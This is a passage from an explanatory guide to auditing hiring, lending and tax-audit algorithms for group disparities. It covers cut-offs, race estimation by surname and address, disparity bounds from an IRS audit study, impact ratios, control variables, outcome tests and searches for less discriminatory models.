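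Long thinks that separate cut-offs can be right if an error does more harm to one group than to another. For example, pre-trial detention may do more damage to Black defendants and their communities, which would be a reason to require a higher risk before detaining them. He denies that a difference in base rates alone justifies separate cut-offs. He imagines that officials give high-risk people money instead of detaining them. Equal false positive rates would then require Black defendants to have a much higher risk score than white defendants before they received any money, which hardly anyone would defend as fair.

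US employers cannot use this option because of the 1991 ban on separate cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. During the 1980s, many public employment offices ranked jobseekers on a federal aptitude test by their percentile within their own racial group, and Congress ended the practice. The ban also covers any attempt to "otherwise alter the results" of employment tests on these grounds. As in *Manhart*, the objection is that two people with the same score would receive different decisions because of their race or sex. Some published methods for making algorithms fair convert scores into percentiles within each group, so an employer that adopted one to comply with the law could violate the ban.

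Whether a model may use group membership to make its predictions is harder to decide. Hellman distinguishes different cut-offs from different "tracks", in which a model uses race to determine which other facts are informative. Unstable housing might predict reoffending among white people but not among Black people, and a model that took this into account would be more accurate. She argues that using tracks need not be disparate treatment. Other scholars disagree, and in employment the broad wording of the 1991 ban makes the approach especially risky. Courts have been more receptive in criminal justice. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a risk tool that used sex to improve its accuracy, but the court was considering due process and did not decide whether the tool violated equal protection.

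An American employer can still change the cut-off for everyone. After *Ricci*, it should do so before ranking any applicants and should record a job-related reason, since the Office of Legal Counsel objects even to neutral changes meant to alter the racial balance.

### Recording the choice

The people who set a cut-off should write down the weighing at the time, in words that a manager outside the technical team can challenge. "We interview anyone with at least a 20% chance of performing well, because losing a good candidate costs us about as much as four wasted interviews" is a claim that someone can check against the cost of a vacancy and the hours that interviewers spend. "Threshold set to 0.2 after optimisation" is not. The record should contain:

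- the cut-off as a score and as a probability, with the past cases used to convert one into the other;
- the cost given to each error, the evidence for it, and whether it includes losses to the people rejected or flagged;
- any limit on places or budget that determined the cut-off, and who set that limit;
- the other cut-offs considered, with the selection rate and the number of each kind of error by group;
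- the measure of fairness that took priority, and the gaps in other measures that managers accepted as a result;
- the name of the person who approved the choice, the date, and the changes that would reopen it, such as a new model or a different mix of applicants.

The auditor should compare this record with the live settings, because a manager who was short of staff may have lowered the cut-off without telling anyone. If there is no record, the auditor can still calculate the weighing of errors that the cut-off implies, and should report it along with the fact that nobody at the organisation could explain it.

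## Measuring disparities between groups

An auditor who wants to know whether a system disadvantages a group must first find out who belongs to that group. Age and sex are often on file, but race, religion and disability usually aren't. The auditor can ask people, match them to records held elsewhere, or estimate which group they belong to.

### Self-reports and linked records

People's own answers are normally the best evidence of which group they belong to, though US law is inconsistent about collecting them. Mortgage lenders must ask applicants about race and, as Black and colleagues explain, must publish data on individual loans to help others look for discrimination. For most other kinds of credit, Regulation B has long barred lenders from asking. Some people decline to answer, so the auditor should calculate a selection rate for them too. If that rate differs greatly from the overall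 rate, leaving them out may change the result.

US employers may soon hold less data on their workers' race and sex. From 1966 the EEOC required private employers with at least 100 workers to report their staff by job category, race and sex each year. On 8 December 2026 it voted 2–1 to end the requirement, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that companies had misused the data to favour some groups, and that the agency can still subpoena data when it investigates. Karla Gilbride, a former general counsel of the agency, said it would lose a quick way to decide which employers to examine.

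The employers' reports counted employees but not rejected applicants, so nobody could calculate selection rates from them. Ending them would still matter to auditors, because the EEOC (2026) also proposed to drop the related record-keeping duties, and employers may stop asking for demographic information. Littler's *EEOC Proposes Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* notes that some states, including Massachusetts, Illinois and California, have their own reporting rules.

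Linking records can supply some of the missing demographic data. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, matched tax returns by name and address to North Carolina's voter register, which records the race that voters report. They found a unique match for 47% of records. Treasury economists did the matching separately from the main analysis and excluded all information on voting and party. The method's weakness is that registered voters with a stable address may differ from everyone else. The researchers used the matched records mainly to check national estimates of race.

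### Estimating race from names and addresses

The usual method of estimating a person's race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines two weak clues, surname and address.

1. Look up the surname in a census table that gives the share of people with that name in each racial group.
2. For each group, find the share of all its members who live in the person's neighbourhood.
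3. Multiply the two figures for each group.
4. Divide each product by the sum of the products, so that the results add up to 1.

Suppose 70% of people with a certain surname are white, 20% are Black and 10% are Hispanic. A person with that surname lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 1 in every 100,000 white Americans, 5 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 2 in every 100,000 Hispanic Americans.

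| Group | Share of people with the surname | Members per 100,000 living in the area | Product | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.37 |
| Black | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.53 |
| Hispanic | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.11 |

The surname alone suggests that the person is white, but adding the address makes Black the most likely group. (The probabilities add up to 1.01 because of rounding.) A common mistake at the second step is to use the racial make-up of the neighbourhood. The surname table already reflects the size of each group, so this counts group size twice.

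The method assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group, which is only roughly true. Elzayn and colleagues added first names, which identify Black Americans better than surnames do, and compared their estimates with the North Carolina register. The estimates ranked people well, with an AUC of 0.90, but worked less well as labels. Labelling everyone with a probability of at least 50% as Black would have missed 32% of Black taxpayers, and 35% of the people labelled Black would not have been Black. A 90% threshold would have missed 71% of Black taxpayers. An auditor should therefore use the probabilities themselves rather than turn them into labels.

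### How estimation errors distort a disparity

Even well-calibrated probabilities can give the wrong disparity. For example, an agency might investigate some of 2,000 people, half from group A and half from group B. The auditor sees only the first and last columns of the table below and the total number of people in each row.

| Estimated probability of belonging to B | People | Investigated, A | Investigated, B | Investigated, all |
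|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 800 from A, 200 from B | 4% | 10% | 5.2% |
| 0.8 | 200 from A, 800 from B | 6% | 12% | 10.8% |

The agency investigates 11.6% of B and 4.4% of A, a true gap of 7.2 percentage points. One way to estimate this gap is to count each person partly in both groups, in proportion to their probability of belonging to each. This probabilistic estimator gives 9.7% for B and 6.3% for A, a gap of only 3.4 points, because each estimated group includes many people from the other.

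The linear estimator fits a straight line to the investigation rates and extends it to probabilities of 0 and 1. Here the rate rises by 5.6 points as the probability rises by 0.6, or 9.3 points over the full range. This estimate is too high because the agency investigates people in the second row more often whatever their group, perhaps because they live in poorer areas. The estimate includes this difference as if it were due to group membership.

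Elzayn and colleagues derived the size of both errors for large samples. Let Y be 1 for a person whom the agency investigates and 0 otherwise, let B be 1 for a member of the group and 0 otherwise, and let b be the estimated probability of membership. If the probabilities are calibrated,

probabilistic estimate = true gap − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

linear estimate = true gap + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b).

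The first covariance is positive if, among people with the same estimated probability, the agency investigates actual members of the group more often. The second is positive if, among people who actually belong to the same group, it investigates those with higher estimated probabilities more often. If both are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates, as it does above. If both are negative, the gap still lies between them, but the upper and lower bounds swap. If the signs differ, the auditor can't bound the gap this way. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) extends the approach to other measures of fairness.

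The auditor needs outside evidence for the signs. Without any assumption about them, the 160 people the agency investigated could all belong to B or all to A, and the gap could be anything from 16 points in one direction to 16 in the other. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) concludes more generally that estimated membership alone usually can't determine a disparity.

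Another option is to correct the estimate using a different assumption. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and Goldin, 2023) notes that errors in BISG generally make disparities look smaller than they are. The paper's correction assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share other recorded characteristics. In a test on party registration in North Carolina, the correction reduced the error by up to 84%. The assumption seems risky in hiring, where recruiters read applicants' names and may be influenced by them.

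### Racial disparities in US tax audits

Elzayn and colleagues applied the bounds to about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited about 780,000. The IRS does not collect taxpayers' race. The probabilistic estimator gave a tax-audit rate of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, and the linear estimator gave 1.71% and 0.36%. The gap is therefore between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, and Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

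The researchers expected both covariances to be positive. Names and addresses don't fully capture racial differences in marriage, which affects the risk of a tax audit, and people with more distinctively Black names tend to have lower incomes. In the North Carolina records, where they knew the taxpayers' race, both covariances were positive for taxpayers as a whole. The actual gap in those records was 0.84 points, or 1.28 after they weighted the sample to resemble the whole country.

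The bounds worked less well for people who did not claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment for workers on low and middle incomes. For them the national bounds were 0.10 and 0.18 points, but the weighted gap in North Carolina was 0.27. The researchers had warned that they could not establish the sign of the second covariance for this group. They describe the North Carolina gap as similar in magnitude to the upper bound, although it is about 50% larger.

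Uncertainty about race also makes the results less precise than they first appear. The 95% confidence interval for the lower bound is 0.81 to 0.82 points when the race probabilities are taken as given, but 0.73 to 0.91 when the calculation allows for sampling error in the tables of first names and neighbourhoods. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024), which introduced this second calculation, finds that such uncertainty generally has little effect on the variance. Here the effect was large, but the interval stayed well above zero. Other ways of estimating race gave lower bounds between 0.70 and 1.02 points and upper bounds between 1.27 and 1.74.

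Most of the gap came from people who claimed the EITC. The IRS audits claimants of every race more often than other taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim. But even among claimants, Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. To find out why, the researchers used almost 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, which reveal errors on returns that the IRS would not normally have checked. They simulated several ways of choosing the same number of claimants to audit.

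| How the IRS might choose EITC claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Its actual selection in 2014 | 2.99% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of tax credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of tax credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The rates come from the probabilistic estimator. The direction of the disparity depends on whether the IRS looks for overclaimed credits or for all unpaid tax. Black claimants more often made errors about which children they could claim, while the claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black. The IRS's own selection model is confidential, but government documents describe its main programme for these claimants as a search for people ineligible for credits, and simulating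 such a search produces rates close to the actual ones. Looking for all unpaid tax would be more expensive, because auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the agency about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns.

### Comparing selection rates

Once the auditor knows or has estimated group membership, the basic calculation is the impact ratio, which is the lower selection rate divided by the higher. The employer with 2,000 applicants interviewed 30% of group A and 21% of group B, so its impact ratio is 0.70, which fails the four-fifths rule.

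Chance alone could produce some difference, so the auditor also divides the gap by its standard error, the typical size of the gap that chance would produce if both groups had the same underlying rate. With selection rates pA and pB, group sizes nA and nB, and an overall rate p,

number of standard errors = (pA − pB) / √[p(1 − p)(1/nA + 1/nB)].

The overall rate is 26.4%, which gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The 9-point gap is therefore about 4.5 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 times. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about jury selection, the Supreme Court said a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make random selection suspect. Many courts and experts have since used two as the threshold, which corresponds roughly to a 5% chance of a false alarm.

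The ratio and the significance test answer different questions, and they can disagree in either direction.

| Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio | Standard errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 of 1,200 (30%) | 168 of 800 (21%) | 0.70 | 4.5 | Both tests flag it |
| 18 of 60 (30%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 0.67 | 1.1 | Only the ratio flags it |
| 30,000 of 100,000 (30%) | 29,000 of 100,000 (29%) | 0.97 | 4.9 | Only the significance test flags it |

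With only 100 applicants, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in the second row about a quarter of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.32 to 1.38, so the data are compatible with both severe discrimination against B and a considerable advantage for it. An employer can't cite this result as evidence of fairness. The gap in the third row is almost certainly real but small. B gets about 500 fewer interviews than it would at the overall rate.

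A court or manager needs both figures and the number of people affected. In the running example, that number is 43, the interviews that would have to move from A to B to equalise the rates. The auditor should also give a confidence interval for the ratio, which here is 0.60 to 0.82. The employer almost certainly selects the groups at different rates, but it is slightly less certain that its long-run ratio is below 0.80.

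The four-fifths rule appears in the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, but some papers treat it as Supreme Court doctrine. Chien and colleagues, for example, write that the Court endorsed it in *Griggs*, but that case was decided in 1971, before the Guidelines existed.

The rule also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If the employer's auditor compared rejection rates, 70% for A and 79% for B, the ratio would be 0.89. The choice of outcome makes a large difference when the outcome is rare. By the probabilistic estimates, 98.8% of Black taxpayers and 99.6% of others were not audited, a ratio of 0.99, even though Black taxpayers were 2.9 times as likely to be audited. When an outcome is rare and harmful, the auditor should compare how often each group experiences it.

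### Comparing scores

Selection rates describe what happens at one cut-off. A lender that sets interest rates from a score may not have a cut-off, and an employer may want to know about a disparity before choosing one. The standardised mean difference works in both cases. It is the gap between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of scores within the groups, a measure of how widely those scores vary.

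Suppose applicants from group A score 62 on average and applicants from group B score 57.8, with a standard deviation of 15 in both groups. The standardised difference is 4.2/15, or 0.28. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the selection rates at three cut-offs would be as follows.

| Cut-off | Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79% | 70% | 0.89 |
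| 70 | 30% | 21% | 0.70 |
| 92 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.50 |

The same model can easily pass the four-fifths rule at a low cut-off and badly fail it at a high one. If an employer reports the ratio from a trial with a low cut-off, then uses a high one to fill a few sought-after jobs, the reported ratio does not measure the disparity in its actual hiring. The standardised difference in average scores does not depend on the cut-off, but it has no agreed legal threshold and may not reflect differences at the extremes. Two groups can have equal averages while one has far fewer very high scores, so the auditor should also compare selection rates at the cut-off in use.

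### Who is in the comparison

The employer might object that the 2,000 applicants included people who could not have been hired because they lacked a required licence. Suppose 1,000 of the 1,200 applicants from group A and 560 of the 800 from group B had the licence. Among licensed applicants, the model's selection rates are 36% for A and 30% for B, the impact ratio is 0.83, and the gap shrinks to 2.4 standard errors.

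The narrower pool is the right one for judging the model, since the model did not create the licence requirement. But the requirement is also a selection practice, and it let through 83% of A and 70% of B, a ratio of 0.84. Each stage passes the four-fifths rule, yet the ratio for the whole process is 0.84 × 0.83, or 0.70. An auditor who reports only one stage can miss most of the disparity, but the total alone doesn't show which practice caused it. Chien and colleagues list this kind of cascading bias as one of five problems on which enforcers need more help from researchers.

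Under Title VII, a balanced overall result doesn't excuse a stage of a selection process that disproportionately excludes one group. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates for promotion and 80% of white candidates passed a written test, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates who had taken the test and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that this result was no defence to a claim by the Black candidates who had failed the test.

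Application records can omit people who were deterred from applying. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), women challenged Alabama's minimum height and weight for prison guards. The Court allowed them to rely on national figures because people who know they fall short may not apply. Those figures showed that the rule excluded about 41% of women and less than 1% of men. Similarly, an advertised requirement for an online assessment may deter some disabled people from applying, so the model never scores them. Records can also include the same person more than once. If one person applies 100 times, the auditor should usually count the person once, or at least adjust the standard error, because the 100 rejections are not independent evidence.

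When no applicant records survive, the auditor has to compare hires with the people who could have applied, and the result can depend entirely on how the auditor defines that group. *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977) concerned a district outside St. Louis that had hired 405 teachers in two years, 15 of them Black. Black teachers made up 15.4% of the area's teachers if the area included the city, and 5.7% if it did not. At 15.4%, the district would have been expected to hire about 62 Black teachers, and the shortfall is about 6.5 standard deviations. At 5.7%, the expected number is about 23, and the shortfall is 1.7 standard deviations. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the trial court to decide which comparison was right.

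A similar problem arises when vendors combine data from several employers, which New York City's rules on hiring tools sometimes allow. In this invented example, both employers use the same tool.

| | Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer X | 100 of 200 (50%) | 280 of 800 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Employer Y | 160 of 800 (20%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 0.50 |
| Combined | 260 of 1,000 (26%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 1.00 |

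Both employers select people from B at a much lower rate, but B has the highest rate in the combined figures because most of its members applied to the less selective employer. The last ratio is therefore 1.00. If a group applies mostly to very selective employers, pooling can also create a disparity where no employer has one.

The remedy is to compare the groups within each employer and then add up the shortfalls. Members of B made up 80% of applicants at X, so at equal interview rates they would have received 304 of the 380 interviews, 24 more than they did. At Y the shortfall is 16. The total shortfall of 40 interviews is about 5.1 standard errors, which is stronger evidence than either employer provides alone. The same calculation works for different jobs, offices or hiring rounds within one organisation.

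### Small groups and repeated comparisons

Comparing outcomes by race and by sex separately can miss a disparity. Suppose an employer receives equal numbers of applications from Black men, Black women, white men and white women. If it interviews 40% of white men and Black women but 20% of Black men and white women, the interview rate is 30% for each race and each sex. In the tax study, the disparity was widest among unmarried men who claimed both the EITC and dependants. In this group, the audit rate was more than 4 percentage points higher for Black men than for other men.

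Smaller groups give less certain results. An auditor needs roughly 860 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true impact ratio of 0.80 when the higher selection rate is 30%. Few employers have that many applicants of each race and sex for one job. For very small groups, an exact test, which counts the possible ways of allocating the interviews, is better than the standard-error formula, but it can't make up for a lack of data. The auditor can combine hiring rounds, provided the model and the job have not changed, and should say plainly when a group is too small to judge.

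A small group can also distort the other groups' ratios. If 5 of 10 applicants from a third group get interviews, its rate of 50% becomes the benchmark and the ratio for group A falls from 1.00 to 0.60. If two of those five had been rejected instead, the small group's rate would be 30% and group A's ratio would still be 1.00. The auditor should also report the ratio against a large reference group.

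Testing many groups, jobs and stages will produce false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons and no discrimination, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant disparity at the usual 5% level. A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which in this example raises the threshold for each from about 2 standard errors to about 3. This protects the organisation but makes disparities affecting small groups even harder to detect. A reasonable compromise is to name the few main comparisons in advance, apply the usual standard to those, and treat the rest as leads to check on new data. The report should state how many comparisons the auditor made. Otherwise an organisation could test 20 versions of a subgroup and publish only the one that showed no significant disparity.

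### Control variables

Organisations often attribute a disparity to some relevant difference between the groups. The auditor can test this by comparing people who are alike in that respect, either by dividing them into bands or by using a regression, which estimates the gap that remains when other variables are equal. The choice of control variables often determines the result.

A legitimate control is a factor that the organisation has a lawful reason to consider and whose value its own people or software did not determine, such as a licence that the job requires. A tainted control is one that discrimination may already have affected. Suppose a company promotes 50% of the staff whom supervisors rate highly and 10% of the rest. Supervisors give high ratings to 60% of group A but to only 30% of equally good workers in group B. The promotion rates are then 34% for A and 22% for B. An analyst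 who controls for ratings will find no gap, because the company treats people with the same rating in the same way, and will miss the discrimination in the ratings themselves. Job grade, past salary and previous disciplinary action can hide discrimination in the same way if the employer decided them.

Controlling for the model's own score is a serious mistake when measuring gaps in decisions between groups. If the cut-off is the same for everyone, two people with the same score always receive the same decision, so the measured gap will be zero whatever harm the inputs do. Controlling for every input has the same effect when the model doesn't use group membership. This kind of regression makes sense for auditing a loan officer, who might treat identical applicants differently.

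The auditor should add controls one at a time, give a reason for each one, and report the disparity before and after. For a doubtful control such as ratings, the auditor can first test whether it predicts an independent measure equally well in each group. If members of group B who receive a middling rating produce as much as members of group A who receive a high one, the rating is a poor control.

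The tax study shows how closely this choice depends on the system's purpose. Elzayn and colleagues wanted to compare claimants who had underpaid by the same amount, but the IRS learns that amount only by auditing a return, so they combined data from the random audits and the ordinary ones. For example, if 10% of a group's members underpaid by an amount within a certain range, but 20% of its audited members did, then members in that range are audited at twice the group's overall rate. At every level of underpayment, the audit rate was higher for Black claimants.

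Black claimants overclaim credits more on average, so controlling for overclaimed credits would explain part of the disparity, but not all of it. A defender of the IRS could call this the fairer control because the agency was looking for overclaimed credits. But using it takes for granted the agency's decision to concentrate on credits, which a critic would challenge. Reporting both comparisons shows readers how much of the disparity depends on that policy.

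### The outcome test

Statistical controls can't account for qualifications that nobody recorded. The outcome test avoids the need for controls by comparing how the people selected from each group turned out. The economist Gary Becker proposed it for mortgage lending, reasoning that if a bank demands more of Black applicants, the Black borrowers it accepts should default less often than the white ones. In hiring, the equivalent sign of discrimination would be that the people selected from group B perform better than those from group A.

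The reasoning applies to people who only just succeeded, but the usual test compares averages over everyone who succeeded. The table describes two invented employers and gives each applicant's true chance of performing well.

| Employer and group | Interviewed | Rejected | Share of interviewees who perform well |
|---|---|---|---|
| First employer, A | 100 people with a 90% chance, 100 with 60% | None above 50% | 75% |
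| First employer, B | 20 people with a 90% chance, 80 with 60% | None above 50% | 66% |
| Second employer, A | 100 people with a 90% chance, 100 with 60% | None above 50% | 75% |
| Second employer, B | 100 people with a 75% chance | 100 people with a 60% chance | 75% |

The first employer applies the same standard to both groups, interviewing everyone with more than a 50% chance. An outcome test would still suggest that it favours B, because B's interviewees perform worse on average. The second employer rejects 100 people from B who are as promising as many of the people it interviews from A, but the outcome test shows no disparity. This is the same infra-marginality problem that affects error rates.

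This comparison is easier for an auditor of a scoring model than for someone studying human decisions, because the scores identify the people near the cut-off, whose later performance needs to be compared. But there may be too few of them for a reliable comparison. Suppose 65 of the 528 interviewees scored close to the cut-off, 40 from A and 25 from B, that the employer hired them all, and that about half performed well. The standard error of the difference between the groups would be about 13 percentage points, so only a gap of about 25 points or more could be distinguished from chance. A wider band of scores would include more people but bring back the problem with averages, so it is better to combine several hiring rounds if the model has stayed the same.

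The test also works only if outcomes are recorded fairly. If supervisors underrate people from B by about as much as the model does, people from B near the cut-off will appear to perform no better than those from A, and the test will detect neither error. Loan repayments and sales figures are less prone to this problem than ratings, although a lender can raise a group's default rate by offering it worse terms.

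## Testing the justification and searching for a less discriminatory model

The employer whose model produced an impact ratio of 0.70 can still defend it by showing that the scores predict who will do the job well. If they do, the next question is whether another model would predict about as well while rejecting fewer people from group B. In an American lawsuit, the employer must prove the first point and the claimant the second. An auditor should test both, whoever is paying for the audit.

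### Does the score predict good work?

The Supreme Court set a demanding standard for this kind of evidence in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). A North Carolina paper mill had used aptitude tests for years, and about four months before trial it hired a psychologist to validate them. He spent half a day at the mill and designed a study in which supervisors compared workers in pairs and picked the better one. The Court found the study inadequate because nobody had told the supervisors what "better" meant, and the test scores matched their choices in only some jobs. The workers in the study were also experienced and white, while many of the new applicants who took the tests were inexperienced and nonwhite.

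A study of a machine-learning model can fail in the same ways. The auditor should check that the employer defined its measure of performance before seeing the results, that the people in the study held the job in question, and that the model was not trained on their records. Ideally, those people applied for the job after the period covered by the training data, because models often do worse on later cases.

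An employer can usually study only the people it hired, which makes a useful score look less predictive than it is. Suppose scores and performance follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.40 among all applicants, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among the top 26.4% of scorers, the correlation falls to about 0.21 because their scores are all fairly high. Statisticians can correct for this, but the correction assumes that the relationship also holds among rejected applicants, whose performance the employer hasn't observed.

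A score may also predict well in one group and badly in another, which specialists call differential validity. In this invented study, an employer compares the scores of people it hired with their performance after a year.

| Score | Group A, performed well | Group B, performed well | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 of 100 (70%) | 33 of 60 (55%) | 103 of 160 (64%) |
| Low | 40 of 100 (40%) | 30 of 60 (50%) | 70 of 160 (44%) |

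The combined figures make the score look valid, but most of the evidence comes from A. In B, high scorers did better by only 5 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of about 9. That alone doesn't prove that the score works worse for B, since B's sample is smaller. The auditor has to compare the 30-point difference in A with the 5-point difference in B, and the gap between them is about 2.2 standard errors. The employer should have to explain this gap and should look for a model that identifies B's best applicants more reliably.

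Lenders often apply a weaker test or none. Black and colleagues interviewed a lawyer whose institution accepts a disparity if the model's predicted default rate for each group is in line with that group's past rate. Another lawyer's firm often doesn't test ordinary credit models because it is confident it could defend them as common practice. A match with past rates shows only that the predictions are right on average for each group. A lender could achieve it by predicting the group's past default rate for every Black applicant, which wouldn't help identify which of them are likely to repay.

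Accuracy is also weak evidence when the measure of performance is biased, and the bias can distort the search for an alternative model. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 workers, 50 of whom are good, and supervisors recognise all 50 in A but only 30 in B. A model that classified every worker correctly would agree with the supervisors' ratings in 180 of 200 cases, or 90%. A model that copied the supervisors' prejudice would agree in every case. The fair model would appear 10 percentage points less accurate, and a manager could reject it for that reason. The auditor should therefore resolve any doubts about the performance measure before comparing models.

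### Why equally accurate models can differ in disparity

Two models can each misjudge 20% of applicants but misjudge different people. A model learns from a limited sample, often starting from random settings, and many combinations of weights fit that sample about equally well, which researchers call model multiplicity. Each combination ranks the applicants slightly differently. The strongest and weakest applicants tend to keep their places, but near the cut-off, where scores are close together, small differences between models affect who gets an interview. If more members of B happen to move above the cut-off than below it, the disparity shrinks with little or no loss of accuracy.

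Suppose the employer with 2,000 applicants finds a second model that also forwards 528 people, 336 from A and 192 from B. The selection rates are 28% and 24%, and the impact ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.86. The second model keeps 468 of the people the first one chose and replaces the other 60, 42 from A and 18 from B, with 18 from A and 42 from B. This moves a net 24 interviews from A to B, a little over half of the 43 that would have to move to equalise the rates.

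Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, measured how much such models can differ. Using public data on incomes, employment and mortgages, they trained 5,000 models of each of three common types on samples of 3,000 records. The gap in selection rates between white and other people often varied by about 20 percentage points between models, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than 5 points. A lender should expect a smaller improvement, because commercial credit models learn from hundreds of thousands or millions of records, and Hays and colleagues expect larger samples to leave less room for variation.

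### Ways to search

Drop-one analysis is the oldest of the common methods. The analyst removes one input, retrains the model and records its accuracy and disparity, then restores the input and repeats the process with the next. This takes little computation, is easy to explain, and works if a single input causes most of the disparity. But if postcode and commuting distance both carry information about race, removing only one will change little because the model can use the other. For a model with 30 inputs, drop-one analysis also tests only 30 of more than a billion possible combinations.

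In a broader search, the analyst trains many candidate models by varying the random starting point, the sample of records, the inputs or the technical settings, then discards those below a minimum level of performance and keeps the one with the smallest disparity. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) simulates searches of up to 100 candidates. On income data, the chosen model's disparity on new cases was smaller than the average candidate's by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, 1.7 for logistic regression, and 1.0 or less for random forests, which combine many decision trees. The chosen random forests also predicted slightly better than average, while the chosen logistic regressions predicted worse. The search produced no reliable improvement on a small German credit dataset, which had little disparity to begin with.

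The analyst can instead change what the model is trying to do. An ordinary model minimises its prediction error. With a disparity penalty, it minimises

prediction error + λ × disparity,

where λ (lambda) is a number that the analyst chooses. At zero the analyst gets the ordinary model back, and as λ rises, the model accepts more error in exchange for a smaller gap. In a related technique, adversarial debiasing, a second model looks for disparities in the first one's output and feeds them back as a signal to correct. These methods go straight for the disparity instead of waiting for a lucky draw. Hays and colleagues found that the resulting models had lower disparities in general and still varied a good deal, so a firm could train several and choose among them.

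| Method | What the analyst changes | Where group data enter | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop one input | One input at a time | Comparison of finished models | Misses disparities that several inputs carry together |
| Many candidates | Random starting point, sample, settings or inputs | Comparison of finished models | The best result may owe a lot to luck |
| Disparity penalty | The goal of training | Training itself | Greater legal risk in the United States |

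*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) points out that most work on finding such alternatives searches within one type of model. It uses mortgage lending as its case and recommends comparing different types as well, since a firm may have already ruled out an improvement by choosing one type. A search that keeps the original target can miss even larger improvements. Changing the target from medical costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients whom the hospital model selected, and a model still trained to predict costs would be unlikely to match this, however often it was retrained.

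Firms object that a search could go on forever. Hays and colleagues answer with a stopping rule. Let u be the smallest gap found so far, t the number of models trained, and δ (delta) the risk of error that the firm accepts. If the candidates come from independent runs of the same procedure, the expected improvement from one more model is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

u × [1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))].

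The part in square brackets is an upper limit on the chance that the next model will beat the best one, and u is an upper limit on how much it could improve, since the gap can't shrink below zero. With a gap of 4 points and a 5% risk, the limit is about 0.45 points after 61 models and 0.1 points after about 350. The rule is cautious, since the actual improvement in the experiments had fallen to hundredths of a percentage point per model after about 60 models. Each of those models cost about $0.00004 to train, so expense would not have justified stopping early, though a large commercial model costs far more. The rule also doesn't cover what a different procedure might find.

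### Checking an alternative on new data

The model that scores best among many candidates will usually look better than it is. Suppose an analyst trains 100 models, each of which replaces 60 of the original 528 people, and none is any less discriminatory than the original. On the same 2,000 applicants, the best-scoring model would still give B about 13 more interviews by chance alone, which would raise the impact ratio from 0.70 to about 0.78. To guard against this, the analyst needs three separate sets of records: one to train the models, one to choose among them, and one to test the chosen model once.

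Suppose the alternative's ratio of 0.86 came from a test on 2,000 applicants whose data weren't used to choose it. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.74 to 1.00, so the employer can't yet be sure that the true ratio exceeds 0.80. But the improvement over the original model is clear, because members of B made up 18 of the 60 people the new model dropped and 42 of the 60 it added, a difference of about 4.4 standard errors. An analyst who treated the two models' results as unrelated samples, ignoring the 468 people they agree on, would get only 1.8 standard errors and might wrongly dismiss the alternative.

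Performance is harder to compare, because the original model rejected the 60 people whom the alternative adds, so the employer has no performance data for them. Suppose the employer hired all 528 people the original model chose, and 396 of them (75%) performed well, including 38 of the 60 whom the alternative would drop. The alternative's success rate could then be anywhere from 68%, if none of the 60 added people would have performed well, to 79%, if all of them would have. The employer can't settle the comparison without outcomes for some people below the cut-off, which a small random trial could provide.

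*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a statistical test for alternatives when outcomes are missing in this way. Under its strict definition, an alternative must predict at least as accurately for each group, be at least as fair, and be better in at least one of these respects. A model that predicted better for B but slightly worse for A would not qualify.

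### How much performance to give up

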